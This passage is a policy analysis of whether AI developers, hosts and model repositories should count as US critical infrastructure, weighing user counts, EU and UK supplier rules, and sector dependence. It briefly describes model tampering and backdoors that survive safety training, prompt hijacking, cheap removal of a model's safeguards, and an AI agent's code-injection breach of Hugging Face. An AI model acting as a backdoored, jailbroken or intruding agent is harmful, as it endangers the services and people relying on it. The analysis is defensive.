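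The Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the Union market and harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This partly overlaps with the American definition of critical infrastructure, but the presumption at 10,000 businesses concerns only the market. Röttger and colleagues looked for harms that arise specifically because many people use the same model, and found mainly bias. A chatbot that always argued for one side of a political question would hardly matter with a thousand users, but with a hundred million it could shift public opinion. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". Section 9 requires a plausible catastrophe, so the 10,000-business threshold is not a suitable test for it.

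### Forty-five million people in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which TechRadar puts at roughly a tenth of the population. An equivalent US threshold would be about 34 million users.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These include risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits, data access and transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

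The user figures OpenAI filed rose quickly. Search Engine Land reports 41.3 million average monthly recipients for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. Search Engine Journal reports that the filed figure was about 159.1 million by the time of the designation, three and a half times the designation threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the newest figure, approximately 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. All these figures cover only ChatGPT's search features, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that people who use search are only some of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says it calculated the average solely to comply with the DSA and that the figure should not be used for other purposes.

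Designated services must assess risks including illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Except perhaps for harm to public security, these harms occur while a service is running normally, and most would stop if ChatGPT went offline for a week. An American official who used the same number to address outages would therefore be taking it from a law written to address nearly the opposite problem.

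### The latest figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) adds two figures from the same event: 2.5 million businesses, and more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for office tasks and programming. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), an earlier figure for those two tools, 10 million in July, counted weekly users, not paid subscriptions.

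Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo specifies that these are monthly users. AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine, passed 1 billion monthly users by July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Many people presumably use both, so the combined total could be between a little over 1 billion and about 2 billion.

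The two companies' headline figures are not comparable because ChatGPT's is weekly and the Gemini app's is monthly. A weekly count misses most people who open ChatGPT only once a month, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than 1.2 billion to 1 billion suggests. Both figures are also worldwide, while a US list would need counts of American users. Comparable first-hand figures for Anthropic, Meta and xAI are harder to find, and a test that relied on company announcements would work only for companies that publish their user numbers.

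A single company's figures can vary just as widely. Search Engine Land reported that in February OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The choice of figure could therefore change the company's apparent size by a factor of about 100.

### Who could manage without the service

Most people who use a chatbot for casual tasks such as drafting emails can switch to a rival within minutes. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after stronger competition and a backlash against a new model. This is weak evidence that casual users switch, because growth can slow without existing users leaving.

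Even millions of small losses may not add up to a catastrophe. If 10 million American office workers each lost three hours to an outage, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the loss would be $1.5 billion. That is probably an overestimate, because many of them would do other work in the meantime. The US economy produces more than $80 billion a day, so even this loss would be less than 2% of one day's output.

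A hospital whose software sends every scan to one developer's model can't switch by opening another website, because someone has to connect the new model to the hospital's records and check that it reads scans properly. Four hundred such hospitals would barely affect a count of a billion users. Counting only business customers wouldn't identify them either, and Röttger and colleagues assume that whoever does the counting knows nothing about what people use the model for.

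The people at risk may not be users. The 80-person firm that sorts emergency calls might have 3,000 dispatchers as users, while 4 million residents of those counties rely on the dispatchers. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who are affected by a model without interacting with it, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of the major models. That is sensible for a study of bias, but it leaves out people who call for an ambulance. The study mentions use in infrastructure, healthcare and finance as another meaning of reach, but treats it as out of scope.

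A large number of casual users could endanger a hospital if they switched AI providers at the same time. Switching takes one person minutes, so if ChatGPT failed, hundreds of millions of people might try Gemini in the same hour. Google may not have enough spare chips for them, and a hospital that relied on Google's models could get slow answers or none.

### Why scale alone could matter

The case for counting users is much stronger when the concern is tampering. Someone who secretly altered the model behind ChatGPT could make it recommend a harmful program to people asking for computer help. If one in 10,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users installed the program, the attacker would control 120,000 machines, some of them probably belonging to people who work at banks and utilities. An attacker could also give voters in one state the wrong polling places on election day. The view that reach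 alone doesn't cause catastrophes doesn't address this threat, because Röttger and colleagues were considering ordinary use and gradual bias, not an intruder who chooses the message and when to send it.

The number of users can understate a developer's reach. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had 3 million weekly users in the spring, about a three-hundredth of ChatGPT's total at the time. A developer that made only such a tool would look small by this measure, though millions of other people might use programs written with it.

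Mass theft of users' data is the other harm that grows with the number of users. The thief wants people's conversations with the model rather than its weights. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' plans, and a foreign intelligence service with the chat histories of 50 million Americans could search them for officials to blackmail. The loosest count of users is probably the best one for this harm, because a company may still hold the conversations of someone who stopped using the service a year ago. Active users are the better measure for tampering, because a tampered model can mislead only people who still use it.

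User numbers are also much easier to obtain than the results of a hacking test like Zero Energy, but only if the companies cooperate. Röttger and colleagues think most companies already track these numbers, and that monthly reporting would cost little once it was set up. They reject public substitutes, such as downloads and search traffic, because these measure popularity more than use. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using. Executive Order 13636 gives officials no new power to demand the figures. Even if officials had them, the order's exclusion of consumer information technology services might keep a chatbot used only by the general public off the Section 9 list.

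If Congress or the President removed those obstacles, a threshold of a tenth of the population would be a reasonable trigger for checking how a developer protects its model from tampering and its stored conversations from theft. Officials could require each developer to report both how many active users it has and how many people's conversations it still stores, so that a company couldn't avoid the check by reporting only the smaller number.

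## Dependence of other sectors

Under a dependence test, a developer counts as critical infrastructure if stopping or corrupting its service would make other organisations' essential functions fail or degrade. Officials start from essential services and work back to the models they rely on, so they would probably find the 80-person firm that sorts emergency calls, which the other tests miss. The test also closely follows the statute's focus on consequences. But officials would need information held by thousands of operators and their suppliers.

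### How to trace dependence

Officials would begin with a list of essential functions. They could use CISA's 55 national critical functions, in line with the "functions-based approach" that DHS recommended exploring in 2018. "Supplying electricity" is too broad to investigate, so they would divide it into tasks such as forecasting demand and restarting the grid after a blackout. They would also have to decide how much of each function must survive. PCAST, a council that advised President Biden on science and technology, recommended setting "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. The objective for ambulance dispatch might be to answer 95 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. If a dispatch centre can meet that objective by hand when its model is down, it hasn't failed.

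For each task, officials would then ask operators which models they use and what for. Some operators may not know. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to the systems that run their plants. The warning is plausible, though Lee has a commercial interest in it as head of Dragos, a company that secures such systems.

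The next two questions are what happens if the model stops working and what happens if it gives corrupted answers. An operator can investigate the first by switching the model off during a drill, and could investigate the second by giving staff some false outputs and counting how many they catch.

Officials would then estimate substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully the operator could replace the lost service. A hospital might connect a rival's model in two days but need several weeks to check it. The estimate should also allow for many customers switching at once. If 400 hospitals need a replacement and the rival has spare chips for 50, most will have to wait.

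Last, officials would trace indirect reliance. A water company may buy scheduling software from a firm that uses a developer's model through a cloud company. The water company's contracts might mention neither the developer nor the cloud company. Officials would have to follow each chain of suppliers and look for companies that appear in several chains.

### A worked example

Suppose that officials have done all this for an invented developer, Orrin, that serves three sectors. For each sector, u is the share of essential functions that use Orrin's model, and f is the fraction of those functions' output that disappears without it. The loss per day if all the sector's essential functions stopped is v, the time to switch is d days, and the outage lasts T days. Then

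loss = u × f × v × (the smaller of T and d)

The table shows the losses if Orrin's service disappears for good, so that every customer has to switch.

| Sector | Functions using Orrin (u) | Output lost without it (f) | Loss per day if all functions stopped (v) | Days to switch (d) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 20% | 25% | $8 billion | 20 | $8 billion |
| Payments | 30% | 50% | $10 billion | 2 | $3 billion |
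| Electricity | 5% | 40% | $20 billion | 30 | $12 billion |

The total is $23 billion. Electricity accounts for more than half of it because utilities need a month to switch, even though only one in 20 of their functions uses Orrin. For a one-day outage, the total is $2.3 billion, and about two-thirds of that comes from payments.

Officials would calculate the expected loss by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the chance of a one-day outage in a given year is 20 per cent and the chance of a permanent loss is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.2 × $2.3 billion + 0.01 × $23 billion, or $690 million a year. Officials could use that figure to compare developers and decide how much to spend on protecting them. But the test in Section 9 is whether a catastrophe could reasonably result, so the $23 billion matters more there.

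Tested fallbacks greatly reduce the estimated loss. If the hospitals sign up with a second developer and rehearse the change so that they can switch in one day, their loss falls to $400 million. If the utilities keep an older forecasting program on their own computers and train staff to use it, they might lose 4 per cent of the affected output instead of 40, which would reduce their loss to $1.2 billion. With both changes, the total falls by 80 per cent to $4.6 billion, although Orrin has the same customers and models as before.

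But suppose Orrin and the hospitals' second developer rent computers from the same cloud company, and a hacker disables that company for a month. The hospitals lose both models and need 20 days to move to a third developer hosted elsewhere, so their loss returns to $8 billion and the total rises to $12.2 billion. The utilities' old program keeps working because it runs on their own machines. The second developer's other customers also lose service, and a calculation about Orrin leaves out their losses. In this case the cloud company is a better candidate for the Section 9 list than either developer.

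Losses from tampering have to be calculated differently, because they grow until someone notices. If Orrin's model screens $40 billion of payments a day, and an intruder alters it to let through extra fraud worth 0.1 per cent of that total, the loss is $40 million a day. If nobody notices for 90 days, the loss reaches $3.6 billion, more than the payments sector would lose if Orrin shut down. A second supplier would help during that period only if the banks ran both models and compared the results.

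The sums leave out several things that officials would need to consider separately. A blackout also closes hospitals, so adding up the sectors one by one probably understates the harm. Deaths are hard to express in dollars. And if all the hospitals that use Orrin are in one city, the national figure could be modest even if that city faced the kind of regional catastrophe that Section 9 covers.

### The EU's criteria for suppliers to finance

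The EU already has a dependence test for the financial sector. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* sets out a two-step assessment. The authorities first apply numerical thresholds, counting only services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions.

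| What the authorities count | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of the firms in a category, such as banks or insurers, that use the supplier, and those firms' share of the category's assets | Both at least 10% in the same category |
| Systemically important banks that use the supplier | One bank of global importance, or three of domestic importance, or one of domestic importance with an official score above 3,000 |
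| Other systemic firms that use the supplier | One securities depository, clearing house, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
| Share of firms with no alternative supplier of sufficient capacity, and share for which moving would be highly difficult | Either at least 10% in a category |

A supplier has to meet all of these to reach the second step. Read literally, the rule would exclude an AI developer that every large bank relied on if no systemic firm outside banking used it. The last row would probably be the hardest for many AI developers to meet. If 6 per cent of banks had no alternative and another 9 per cent would find it highly difficult to move, the developer would not meet it, because the rule doesn't add the two shares. Small categories make the first row easier to meet. In a category of eight firms, one customer is 12.5 per cent of the firms and may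 well hold 10 per cent of the assets.

The second step relies on judgement. The authorities consider how badly the firms that use the service would be affected if it ended, whether the supplier depends on the same subcontractors as other suppliers, and whether the systemic firms that rely on it also rely on one another. They also consider whether the service is critical to the firms' work and look again at the alternatives. Under the regulation, they should also assess subcontractors and, where appropriate, designate them. A developer that supplies banks only through a cloud company could therefore qualify.

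Counting only critical or important functions is the most useful idea here for American officials. A bank that uses a developer's model to approve payments adds to the shares, but banks that only let staff draft emails with the same developer's chatbot do not, even if 90 per cent of banks do so.

The evidence comes from registers in which financial firms record their contracts for technology services. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the authorities collected the registers, assessed suppliers with national regulators, and notified those they judged critical. Those suppliers could then respond before the final decision. They had six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, which also notes that the Act exempts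 purely domestic suppliers and companies that serve only their own group. A bank that trained a model only for its own use would therefore not be designated a critical supplier.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, the data companies Bloomberg and LSEG, the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion, and several consultancies and telecoms companies. None of the 19 is a specialist AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do train models, but financial firms depended on their cloud services long before they used those models.

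Anthropic and OpenAI were still not on the list on 3 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Officials at a conference in Paris the day before said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account of the conference.

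DORA lets a supplier apply for designation as critical, and a developer that wants to sell to cautious banks might value the status. Under a European Commission (2025) rule for these applications, the applicant must supply the information showing that it is critical, and the authorities should reject an incomplete application. A similar rule in the United States would give officials some of the evidence they lack, but only about companies that wanted to be listed.

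Once a supplier is designated, the lead overseer can demand information from it, inspect it, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. But many of the suppliers are American, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over the cloud companies, even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

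### Britain and Australia

Britain's regime for "critical third parties" also covers only finance, but it relies more on judgement than on fixed numbers. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

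Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies. The law firm HSF Kramer's analysis, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying in July that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury told the committee that it wants to designate only a small number of suppliers.

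Australia's regime covers sectors beyond finance. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended, the responsible minister can privately declare an asset that is already critical infrastructure to be a "system of national significance". The minister must consider the consequences of serious disruption and any known interdependencies with other critical assets. The government can then require the operator to prepare incident response plans, run exercises and assess vulnerabilities. The regime resembles a Section 9 list in having no numerical thresholds, but it adds duties for operators.

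### Evidence of use and evidence of reliance

Pendleton and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and became exposed to cyber threats that they still struggle to manage. They also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. In the Orrin example, f would then rise every year as experienced staff leave, even if no utility buys another model.

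However, their claim is about AI in general, and much of the AI used in infrastructure has no connection to the best-known developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Treasury report which found that financial institutions had relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. A fraud filter that a bank built in 2014 would keep working if OpenAI closed. The group also cites an Energy Department report on the long use of machine learning to analyse data from grid sensors and power plants.

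The group's examples from government mostly show that agencies use AI, not that they depend on it. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the Transportation Department uses it to predict flight delays. Without these tools, drug reviews might slow down, but flights would continue. The group's military examples come closer to showing dependence. It reports that the armed forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran, and that the Pentagon wants to integrate Palantir's Maven system across its command and control. Officials tracing that dependence would still have to find out which developers' models Maven uses and what commanders would do without them.

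Surveys have the same weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of federal workers use AI or plan to. Planning to use AI is not the same as relying on it, and even a daily user may lose only some convenience if it became unavailable. Interest can also far exceed serious use. A 2025 study found that 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated generative AI tools built for businesses, but only 5 per cent had put them into production. The second figure is surely higher now.

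Programming shows why officials should ask separately about outages and tampering. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, GitHub reports that its Copilot assistant writes on average 46 per cent of code. If Copilot stopped, software already written with it would keep running, but programmers would work more slowly, which would be serious mainly during an emergency repair. Tampering with Copilot could affect software in many sectors at once.

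The closest measure of reliance comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The survey rightly counts important systems instead of employees, but its figure combines all suppliers and doesn't show how many of the systems would fail without the AI.

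Outages should provide better evidence, because they show what happens when customers lose access to a model. On 18 November 2025, the day the EU published its list of 19 suppliers, a fault at Cloudflare left many people unable to reach ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, was not on the list. Although ChatGPT and Claude have different developers, a customer that kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost both.

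Reports of such outages usually give the hours of downtime but seldom describe what happened in hospitals or control rooms. If short outages had already caused disasters, they would probably be well known, which suggests that essential services could mostly cope with a few hours' interruption in 2025. This is weak evidence of how they would cope with a loss lasting weeks, or with an outage in 2027. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report. The figure isn't specific to AI, but it suggests that suppliers' failures regularly affect the financial firms that depend on them.

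A government can also cut off a model deliberately. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's argument that recent US restrictions show how a foreign power could remove British access to key technologies. Customers would need a replacement, as they would after a cyberattack, but a legal restriction could not support a Section 9 listing because it is not a cyber incident.

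### Objections to the test

Much of the information is private. A utility may not want to reveal which supplier's failure could shut it down, and a developer will regard its customer list as a trade secret. Regulators can obtain this information where the law requires firms to keep records, as the EU's registers show. Executive Order 13636 does not give American officials the power to require such records, so they would have to rely on voluntary disclosure, existing regulators in sectors such as banking and electricity, or a new law. They could test the method without a national register by starting with perhaps five functions whose failure would kill people quickly.

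Operators can also change AI developers faster than a register is updated. DORA's authorities may work with data from the end of the previous year, and a bank could have moved its customer service to another developer since then. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, written by Sledjeski for the research organisation MITRE, lists the pace, scale and interdependencies of AI development among the reasons why AI's risks to infrastructure are hard to assess. Outdated records are less of a problem for the uses that matter most, because a hospital or power company that needs weeks to check a replacement can't change its supplier every month. The operators with the longest switching times should therefore have the most stable records. Officials could ask them to report major changes as they happen and other changes in an annual update.

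A developer may not know who depends on it, but under DORA financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, so regulators don't have to rely on the developer to identify its users. This doesn't work when a software supplier adds a model without telling the operator. A contract that requires suppliers to disclose which models they use, and where those models run, would solve most of this problem. Small operators have little power to demand such a clause, so a regulator might have to require it.

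Dependence on a developer should be measured after allowing for fallbacks that operators have actually tested. A developer whose customers could all manage without it for a month shouldn't be on a list of outage risks, however many customers it has. In the Orrin example, fallbacks removed four-fifths of the harm. The European and British regimes both leave financial firms responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, and the FCA specifically mentions contingency planning. But requiring operators to hold fallbacks isn't enough on its own, because fallbacks can fail together, as the hospitals' did when both developers used one cloud company. No single hospital can see that its 400 neighbours are counting on the same spare capacity. A rural hospital may also be unable to afford a fallback, and staff who never work by hand gradually forget how.

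### Why the test fits theft poorly

If a model is stolen, the developer's customers still have a working service. The formula therefore sets both f and the loss to zero for every sector, even if the stolen model can break into power companies' systems. The test would miss a laboratory that keeps a model with exceptional hacking ability to itself.

Dependence on a model makes the theft of its weights more harmful. With a copy of the weights, a criminal can privately try millions of inputs to find ones that produce wrong answers. If dozens of banks screen payments with that model, an input that works on the copy will probably work on all of them. The criminal could then corrupt the service's answers without touching the developer's servers, and officials could estimate the damage as they would for tampering. The same reasoning applies to models that anyone can download, which an attacker doesn't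 need to steal.

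## Developers that publish their model weights

An open-weight developer publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. Several of the most successful are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Users can run a copy on their own computers, adapt it, or pay a hosting company to run it for them. Tampering remains a strong reason to list an open-weight developer as critical infrastructure, but theft and outages are much weaker reasons than they are for a closed developer, because anyone can already download the weights and run them independently.

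### Theft, outages and tampering once the weights are public

Published weights aren't worth stealing, but an open-weight developer also has unpublished weights, such as those of the model it is training now. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. A thief who took the weights that week would have had them only a few days before the public.

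Stealing a developer's unpublished model would be as serious as stealing from a closed developer, so officials worried about theft should look at the developer's best unpublished model and ignore its published ones. More models may be kept unpublished in future. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

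If the developer shuts down, copies of its models that others already run keep working. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company, its guests and its hosts. Those exchanges would continue if Alibaba closed. If Orrin had published its weights and the utilities had run their own copies, its closure would have cost them almost nothing that month instead of $12 billion.

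If the developer closed, customers who use its hosted service would still lose it, and everyone would stop getting updates and fixes. If someone then discovered a phrase that makes the model reveal patient records, each hospital using it would have to find its own repair. A developer still in business could train a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, so faulty copies may stay in use for years.

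Tampering can happen during training, or later if an intruder replaces the file on the official download page. Users can detect a replaced file by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer publishes, unless the intruder has changed the published fingerprint too. This check doesn't reveal tampering during training, because the developer would then publish the fingerprint of the altered model.

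When an intruder alters a model in a hosted service, the change reaches every customer at once, but so does the repair. With published weights, anyone who downloaded a copy before the intruder swapped the file is safe, but anyone who downloaded it afterwards keeps the altered model until they replace it themselves. The change can also pass into models that other people build from the original. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Further training might remove a hidden behaviour, but users can't rely on that. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that behaviour they had hidden in a model could survive later safety training.

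Even when a model's weights are published, discovering that the model has been tampered with can cause an outage. A utility that learns its copy is unsafe must either turn it off or keep using a model that an enemy has altered. If it turns the model off and needs 30 days to install another, the $12 billion loss that publication was supposed to prevent occurs anyway. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That delay would hardly matter if the developer went bankrupt, because the company could keep using its copy in the meantime, but it would matter a great deal if the model turned out to contain a backdoor.

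One advantage of published weights is that outsiders can test the exact file that users run, whereas a closed developer can change a hosted model the day after a test. Even with the weights, testers can easily miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase.

If officials listed an open-weight developer as critical infrastructure, they would mainly need to protect its training data, its training systems and its process for publishing models. The servers it runs for its customers would matter only to the extent that essential services used them.

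### Use by American companies

Measures of how much American companies use these models vary widely. One source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can send requests to many developers' models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that American companies using it had sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 per cent. The share in the first half of 2025 was 4.5 per cent. A later eWeek article, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, put the share at 60 per cent.

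These figures probably overstate use by companies in general, because companies that shop for models in a marketplace are likely to care about price. An OpenRouter analyst told reporters that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. Ramp, which handles spending for businesses, looked instead at which companies were paying. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, 6.1 per cent of Ramp's customers that buy AI paid a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, while OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. In another Fortune article that month, a source warned against concluding that companies are switching entirely to open models, since a company may well use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

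Spending data can miss companies that run the models themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer. Downloads are another measure. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest site for sharing models, says Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads over the past year. But an automated system may download the same model many times, and a hospital may use a model for years after downloading it once.

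Adapting a model suggests more serious interest than downloading it. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a finding that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

None of these figures measures how much hospitals, banks or utilities rely on open-weight models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the chairmen said the companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The case studies in their November report were a holiday rental platform, a food delivery company and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Only Cursor has an obvious link to critical infrastructure, because programmers at a bank or power company might use it to write software.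 The committees call the three cases illustrative and say much of the use is hard to track, so the lack of a known case at a power company is only weak evidence that power companies don't use these models.

### What government testers found

In 2025, NIST found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. By July 2026 the gap in capability was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building software attacks, but it resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. The hijacking result matters more to operators that want to run the model, and the refusal result to potential victims of hackers.

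Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had seen, but in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry still places it behind the leading closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's finding about the model's abilities doesn't depend on theirs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees report that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

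Attackers can therefore harm critical infrastructure with a model that no operator uses. In late September and early October, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Listing DeepSeek as critical infrastructure would not have protected the banks, because the attacker didn't need to steal anything from DeepSeek, interrupt its service or alter its model.

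### Hosts, repositories and companies that adapt models

A bank that pays a cloud company to run an open-weight model depends on that company much as it would on a closed developer. The cloud company can have an outage, and an intruder there could alter the bank's copy of the model. But the bank can move the same weights to another host without checking an unfamiliar model from scratch. If the hospitals in the Orrin example spent most of their 20 days on such checks, they might switch hosts in two or three days. Switching works only if the second host has enough spare chips, so a host is a stronger candidate for listing when few others could take over its customers.

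Hugging Face is a candidate for a different reason. Many developers publish their models there, so an intruder who altered files on the site could do much more damage than an outage would. If the site went down for a week, installed copies of models would keep running. Systems that download a fresh copy whenever they restart would fail, but operators can easily avoid that by storing a copy. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that an AI agent breached the company's production infrastructure in July. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, describes the attack as a new variation on code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run commands it shouldn't. A breach of the site's systems could be the first step toward replacing a model.

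A list limited to developers would leave out Hugging Face, which matters mainly because it distributes other people's models. Section 9 selects infrastructure, so the Secretary could consider Hugging Face's repository if lawyers decided that the exclusion for information technology didn't apply. Hugging Face is American, and CISA can offer it help that the agency couldn't offer most of the developers whose models the company distributes.

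Companies that adapt a model may be more important to its users than the original developer. The 80-person firm that sorts emergency calls might have trained a free model further on old call records without the original developer ever hearing of the firm. If the firm fails, the counties lose their service even though the original model is still available.

The counties may not know where the model came from either. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. An official who asked a utility which models its programmers used might have heard "Composer 2" and not thought of Moonshot. If Moonshot later warned that someone had tampered with its model before release, that utility might not know the warning applied to it.

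### The precedent of open-source software

Governments have already had to deal with free software that many essential services rely on. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program for recording what software does. Volunteers maintain it, and thousands of commercial products contain it. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch, protect or remove the affected software, but it didn't treat the volunteers as operators of critical infrastructure. In a 2023 plan, CISA promised to identify the open-source components that the government and critical infrastructure used most, and to work with the sites that distribute them.

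The European Union also puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell finished products. Under its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, manufacturers must take care when including open-source components. Foundations that support such components have lighter duties and face no fines.

The closest precedent for tampering before release is the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool common on Linux computers. An attacker spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then put a backdoor into official releases in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer investigated why logins were taking half a second longer than usual and found the backdoor before it reached most users.

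The software precedent supports helping the maintainers, watching the repositories and making sellers responsible for what they include, but it only partly applies to models. Nobody can work out what is wrong with a model by reading its billions of weights, as the engineer could by reading the software's code. Fixing a model may also require more training and another round of checks, while programmers can often fix software by changing a few lines. Many open-weight developers also have far more money than the Log4j volunteers. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

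### Foreign developers

The statute covers systems that are vital to the United States, wherever they are. A Chinese developer could therefore matter to American infrastructure, but the US government could do little to protect it. CISA will not send an incident response team to Beijing, and Z.ai's staff can't get American security clearances. Z.ai is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Officials could cooperate more easily with a French or Canadian developer through that country's government.

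If the Secretary listed a Chinese developer under Section 9, the government would have to tell the developer why. The explanation could reveal to the developer, and probably to Chinese intelligence, which American services would suffer most if someone tampered with the developer's models.

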